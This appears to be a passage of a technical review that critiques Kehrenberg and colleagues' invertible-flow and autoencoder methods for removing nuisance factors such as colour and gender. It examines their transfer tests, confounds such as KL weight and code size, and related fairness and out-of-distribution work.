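Kehrenberg and colleagues attribute the cVAE's decline to the limits of the colour label. At σ = 0 the label describes the colour exactly. At higher σ it gives only the average colour for the class, so the encoder must store the difference in z_u for the decoder to reproduce the image. They conclude that z_u must then contain information about s. But the encoder could in principle store only the deviation from the average, which doesn't identify which of the ten colours the label refers to. The code would then hold more information about colour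 without revealing the label.

A simpler baseline converts the images to grey, but this leaves differences in brightness. With the usual weights for red, green and blue, yellow becomes 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, cyan 0.70 and blue 0.11. Of the ten average colours, only red and green have nearly the same brightness, so a classifier could still use brightness to guess most digits.

For photographs of faces, the nuisance factor was gender and the label was whether the person was smiling. The researchers made two biased training sets. In the first, everyone of one gender was smiling and no one of the other was. The second set reversed this. The table gives accuracy and three differences between men and women: the difference in the share predicted to be smiling, in the share of smiling people classified correctly, and in the share of non-smiling people classified correctly. The last method,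 Ln2L, penalises information about the nuisance factor in a classifier's features.

| Training set and method | Accuracy | Gap, positive predictions | Gap, smiling | Gap, not smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pairing: cFlow | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| First pairing: cVAE | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| First pairing: raw images | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| First pairing: Ln2L | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
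| Opposite pairing: cFlow | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Opposite pairing: cVAE | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Opposite pairing: raw images | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Opposite pairing: Ln2L | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The cVAE was almost as accurate as the cFlow and had smaller gaps on every measure. Ln2L's zero gaps in the first pairing don't count in its favor, since its accuracy was close to chance and a classifier that predicts the same label for everyone has no gaps.

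These results don't fit well with the earlier argument that the cVAE should perform poorly because a simple label can't describe everything about gender. The cVAE's null-samples were much blurrier than the cFlow's, but they showed enough of the face for a classifier to recognise a smile, and they revealed less about gender.

### The transfer test

For the transfer test, Kehrenberg and colleagues replaced the digits in the representative set with the letters, clothing and Japanese characters described at the start, coloured the same way as the digits. The new set had 24,000 images in total, as many as the original, and the labelled training digits and test digits stayed the same.

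Both models did worse than before. The cFlow was more accurate than the cVAE at every σ, and its lead grew as σ rose. The researchers report the accuracies only in a graph, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

The cFlow's null-samples kept some of the original colour, but the digits were almost fully intact. The cVAE's were less reliable, and some showed a different digit from the original.

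These two faults could explain why the accuracies changed differently with σ. If some colour remains in the cFlow's null-samples, a classifier can still use it as a shortcut. The shortcut is less useful when the colours vary more, so the classifier may then learn more about shape, and its accuracy did rise steadily with σ. The cVAE's accuracy hardly changed, possibly because some of its null-samples show the wrong digit. If a fifth of them did, an otherwise perfect classifier would be right only about 80% of the time, whatever the colours.

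The invertible network preserved the unfamiliar shapes better, as the many-to-one argument predicts. But the two models also differed in ways unrelated to invertibility.

### Other explanations for the cFlow's lead

#### A higher KL weight

Kehrenberg and colleagues set the cVAE's KL weight β to 0.01 for the original coloured digits, but raised it to 1 in the transfer test because training was otherwise unstable. They changed no other setting, so the cFlow had no comparable disadvantage.

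A simple case shows how much this could matter. Suppose the reconstruction loss is the summed squared error, and some detail of the images varies with variance v, following a normal distribution. Encoding the detail so that an error of D remains takes at least ½ log(v/D) nats, so the smallest possible loss comes from minimising

D + β × ½ log(v/D).

The best choice is D = β/2. If v is smaller than β/2, it is better not to encode the detail at all.

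| Variance of the detail | Share lost at β = 0.01 | Share lost at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 100% |

An autoencoder with β = 1 would therefore leave out small details that it would have kept at β = 0.01. Two digits may differ only in such a detail, like the short stroke that closes a loop. The real cVAE is not linear and its images are not normally distributed, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. But losing small details at a higher β is consistent with some digits losing their identity.

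The cVAE did well on faces with β = 1, so this weight isn't always harmful. However, those experiments used a different reconstruction loss and a larger code, and the encoder had been trained on similar photographs. Running the transfer test with several values of β between 0.01 and 1 would show how much of the cFlow's lead depends on β.

#### Different code sizes

After padding, each digit image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and so does the cFlow's full encoding. The cVAE's encoding for digits has 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 numbers according to the appendix, although the main text gives 256. The cFlow command in Kehrenberg and colleagues' released code assigns 0.2% of the encoding, or about six numbers, to the removed part. If they used the same share in the transfer test, the classifier's null-samples came from about 3,066 numbers for the cFlow and 192 for the cVAE.

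The released command uses 24 steps per level instead of the paper's 16, and three adversaries instead of the paper's five. The project page gives no command for the transfer test. Anyone repeating the experiment would therefore have to reconstruct part of the set-up.

The test is partly meant to measure this difference in code size, because a bottleneck distinguishes an ordinary autoencoder. But an autoencoder doesn't need a code this small. One with a 1,000-number code and a low KL weight might preserve unfamiliar digits much better and still not be invertible. The cFlow also trained for 200 epochs on the original coloured digits, compared with 50 for the cVAE.

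#### A decoder between the code and the classifier

The classifier in the transfer test read null-samples, not codes. Kehrenberg and colleagues refer to its performance on "the cFlow null-samples" and blame the cVAE's results on digits that changed during null-sampling. This affects the two models differently. A cFlow null-sample contains exactly the same information as z_u, whereas the cVAE's decoder can lose some:

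I(y; null-sample) ≤ I(y; z_u).

The decoder had been trained to produce images of letters, clothing and Japanese characters, but here it had to produce digits. It also received ten zeros in place of a colour label, which never happened in training. The zeros may have made an already difficult task harder, but they can't explain the failure alone, because the same procedure worked when the encoder and decoder had been trained on digits. The experiments with random pixels showed that an autoencoder can turn quite different codes into similar images.

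If a 4 is reconstructed as a 9, the encoder could have given it the code of a 9, or the decoder could have drawn the wrong digit. Only the first explanation would support the conjecture about codes. Training a classifier on z_u would help to tell them apart. If the classifier can still distinguish 4s from 9s, the information is in the code and the decoder causes the error.

Null-samples suit the cFlow for another reason. The classifier was a convolutional network, which is designed for images, and the cFlow's null-samples are close to the original images with most of the colour removed. As the previous section suggested, a flow's code for an unfamiliar image may be hard for a simple classifier to use. Null-sampling avoids this difficulty by turning the code back into an image, so the test doesn't show how well a linear probe would do on the cFlow's code.

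#### One family of datasets

All four datasets consist of small, centred shapes on a plain background. Some letters look much like digits (O like 0, S like 5), so the encoders had already seen a few of the shapes. The ten average colours were also the same before and after the transfer. These similarities make this transfer much easier than one between two hospitals or two types of camera would be.

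A greyscale version of the images would have been a useful comparison here too, but the graph of the transfer results includes only the two models and a classifier trained on the raw images. Greyscale conversion needs no encoder and never changes a digit's shape. If it did as well as the cFlow on unfamiliar shapes, there would be little reason to train an invertible network for this task.

### When transfer should work

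Kehrenberg and colleagues expect an invertible encoder to transfer if the nuisance factor looks similar in both datasets and the encoder puts all of that factor, and nothing else, into the removed part. The kept part then contains everything else, even if nothing like it was in the training data. This would be an advantage because a user would need data with the same nuisance factor, but the objects could be different.

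Colour is a good candidate, since a red pixel looks the same in a letter as in a digit. Even so, some colour remained in the cFlow's null-samples. A small example shows how this can happen without any loss of information. Suppose each input consists of its colour c and a measurement m that depends on both colour and shape. In the representative set, m = c + h, where h describes the shape. An additive coupling layer can compute

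k = m − c,

which leaves only the shape, h. The encoder keeps k and puts c in the removed part.

Now suppose the new dataset has thicker strokes, so colour affects the measurement more strongly and m = 1.5c + h. The same layer gives k = h + 0.5c. We can still recover the whole input from k and c, but the classifier reads k, which now includes half of the colour's original effect.

This residue can cause many classification errors when colour and class coincide in the labelled data. Let class A have h = 0 and c = 0 in training, and class B have h = 1 and c = 3. Their kept parts are 0 and 2.5, so a classifier might put the boundary halfway between them, at 1.25. If the colours are random in the test data, an A with c = 3 has a kept part of 1.5 and is classified as a B, while a B with c = 0 has a kept part of 1 and is classified as an A. The classifier gets half the test inputs wrong. If the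 encoder had removed all of the colour, the kept parts would have been 0 and 1, and a boundary at 0.5 would have classified every input correctly.

The adversary would not have detected the problem, because it was trained only on the representative set, where k doesn't depend on the colour. The user can't check for it on the biased labelled data either, because each class there has its own colour. A new classifier could therefore predict the colour from the shape alone, even if the encoder had removed the colour perfectly. To check, the user needs at least a small sample from the new dataset in which colour and class are unrelated.

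*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) describes a design that could measure how similar the nuisance factor has to be in the two datasets for transfer to work. It compares pairs of models that differ only in their training data, with one trained on the same transformations as the target data and the other on different ones. For coloured digits, one encoder could train on letters in the digits' ten colours and another on letters in ten other colours.

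#### Removing too much

Gender is harder to transfer than colour, because removing it also changes features that correlate with it. The cFlow, for example, lightened men's skin and darkened women's, evidently because women in these photographs of celebrities tend to have lighter skin than men. If the encoder were applied to images of patients in a clinic, it might still remove some of the variation in skin tone, even if that variation were unrelated to gender there. A classifier for skin disease might need that information.

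#### An autoencoder before the flow

On the Adult dataset of census records, the cFlow network is not invertible from end to end. Most of the features are categories, such as occupation, and flows are designed for continuous numbers. Kehrenberg and colleagues found they had to pass the records through a pretrained autoencoder first, then train the flow on its codes.

The method roughly matched or beat the baselines on strongly biased data when gender was the nuisance factor and high income was the label. But the flow can't restore information that the autoencoder loses, so the argument for transferring an invertible encoder doesn't apply to this version.

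### Why familiar inputs are not enough

A classifier can fail completely even if the encoder has seen every possible input. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied an objective that spreads out the codes of a dataset as a whole while keeping the codes of each class compact. They proved that a classifier trained before the shift can misclassify the resulting codes even when those codes separate the classes well.

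In their model, an input has two binary features. The first always equals the label. The second usually equals it, but is wrong with probability δ. Consider an encoder that outputs only the second feature:

1. In training, δ = 1%, so a classifier that reads the second feature is wrong 1% of the time.
2. After the shift the correlation reverses, and the second feature is wrong 99% of the time. The classifier's error rises to 99%.
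3. The score for how well the code separates the classes doesn't change at all, because the two classes have simply swapped places.

All four combinations of the features can occur both before and after the shift, so no input is new. In a simulation with δ at or below 0.1% in training, the error after the reversal was 99.9%, even though every combination had appeared in every sample. A new classifier trained after the shift would swap the two predictions. Under the two-probe protocol, the head bias at δ = 1% is 98 points and the shift sensitivity is zero.

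Zhou and colleagues show that an encoder that exactly optimizes the training objective avoids this failure as long as all the combinations can occur in training, but a failing encoder can come arbitrarily close to that optimum. They also trained a ResNet-18 with this objective on Waterbirds, a set of images in which 95% of the water birds appear against water and 95% of the land birds against land. On test images with the opposite backgrounds, its accuracy was 46.84% overall and only 10.90% for water birds on land.

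An invertible encoder would have kept both features. With δ = 1%, the best classifier on that code would use the first feature, which is never wrong. With δ = 0, the two features are equally good in training, so the data don't determine which one the classifier uses. The same is true of shape and colour in the coloured digits at σ = 0. Invertibility keeps shape in the code, but the classifier could still rely on colour, so the method has to remove colour before passing the code to the classifier.

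Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which a fixed classifier stays accurate. For each class y, let ρ_y be the total variation distance between the distributions of its codes before and after the shift, meaning the largest change in the probability of any set of codes. If the classes remain equally common relative to one another, the classifier's error rate changes by at most

Σ p_y ρ_y,

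where p_y is the share of class y. In the example with thicker strokes, half the codes in each class move to a new place, so ρ is 0.5 for both classes and the error can rise by at most 50 percentage points. It does rise by exactly that much. If the encoder removes all of the colour, recolouring the inputs doesn't change the kept parts, so ρ is zero and the classifier remains as accurate as before.

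Making the codes more similar without meeting this condition may not help. *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models* (2026) treats the way laboratories preprocess spectra as a nuisance factor, and measures how far a change of preprocessing moves a code relative to the code's length. During training, this distance fell from 0.334 to 0.041 when the encoder saw the variation in preprocessing, and stayed at about 0.33 in another condition where it did not. But in one case the paper describes, the codes moved closer together and transfer was 21.7 percentage points worse, with losses on all six datasets. Bringing codes together can also move them across a classifier's decision boundary.

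### Transfer to new labels

Two other studies of fair representations report successful transfer, but to new labels rather than new kinds of input. Madras and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, introduced a model much like the cVAE, with an adversary and a decoder that receives the sensitive attribute. They trained it on insurance and medical records of more than 60,000 patients, with age over 70 as the sensitive attribute. They then froze the encoder and trained new classifiers on its codes to predict which of ten medical conditions a patient had made claims for.

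The model gave the fairest predictions for seven of the ten conditions, with only slightly lower accuracy than the other methods. The reconstruction loss was necessary for this because, without it, adversarial training would make the encoder discard everything irrelevant to the original label, including information the new classifiers needed.

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) follows the same set-up with an invertible encoder, which needs no reconstruction loss. Accuracy stayed at 73.8% for one condition and fell from 75.4% to 73.1% for another. The paper doesn't report results for the earlier autoencoder on these two tasks, so the two encoders can't be compared directly.

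The method hides the sensitive attribute without removing any part of the code. It trains a separate flow for each group so that the two groups' codes overlap as closely as possible. In one example, the first group's inputs lie around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the second group's around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label is 1 if both numbers have the same sign. The first flow leaves its inputs unchanged, and the second reverses both signs. The two groups then have the same distribution of codes, so no classifier can tell them apart, but the label is still easy to recover because it is 1 whenever the first number in the code is positive.

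Each of these encoders is invertible, but the pair is not, because the input (3, 3) from the first group and (−3, −3) from the second both get the code (3, 3). This collision is deliberate, and it is harmless because the two inputs have the same label.

The main advantage over adversarial training is a guaranteed limit on how accurately any classifier can identify an input's group from its code. If the two groups are equally common, the limit is (1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the statistical distance between their codes. On the medical records, training reduced Δ from 0.99 to 0.31, which lowered the limit from 99.5% to 65.5%. One adversarial method, by contrast, held its own adversary to 50.0% accuracy on census data, but another attack on the same codes reached 85.2%.

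The guarantee depends on an estimate of each group's input distribution. Balunović and colleagues prove that if each estimate is within ε/2 of the true distribution in total variation distance, the true Δ is at most ε higher than the computed Δ. The same bound would apply to shifted data, with the shifted distributions in place of the true ones. If the new data differed from the training data as much as digits differ from clothing, ε would be so large that the bound would no longer limit Δ.

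### Later work by the same group

Kehrenberg's publication list includes no replication of the transfer test. The group's later autoencoder method, published in final form in 2024 as *Addressing Attribute Bias with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg et al.), needs unlabelled images that resemble the deployment data. The transfer test was meant to simulate having no such images.

Unlabelled images from the right setting don't always determine what the encoder should ignore. In one experiment from the 2022 version, Kehrenberg and colleagues used labelled twos and fours that were all green, and unlabelled ones that were green or purple. An encoder could fit the labels by separating digit from colour, but also by grouping green twos with purple fours and green fours with purple twos. Over 30 runs, the median accuracy on the worse colour was high, but some runs failed badly, and their reconstructed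 images suggested that the encoder had learned the wrong grouping.
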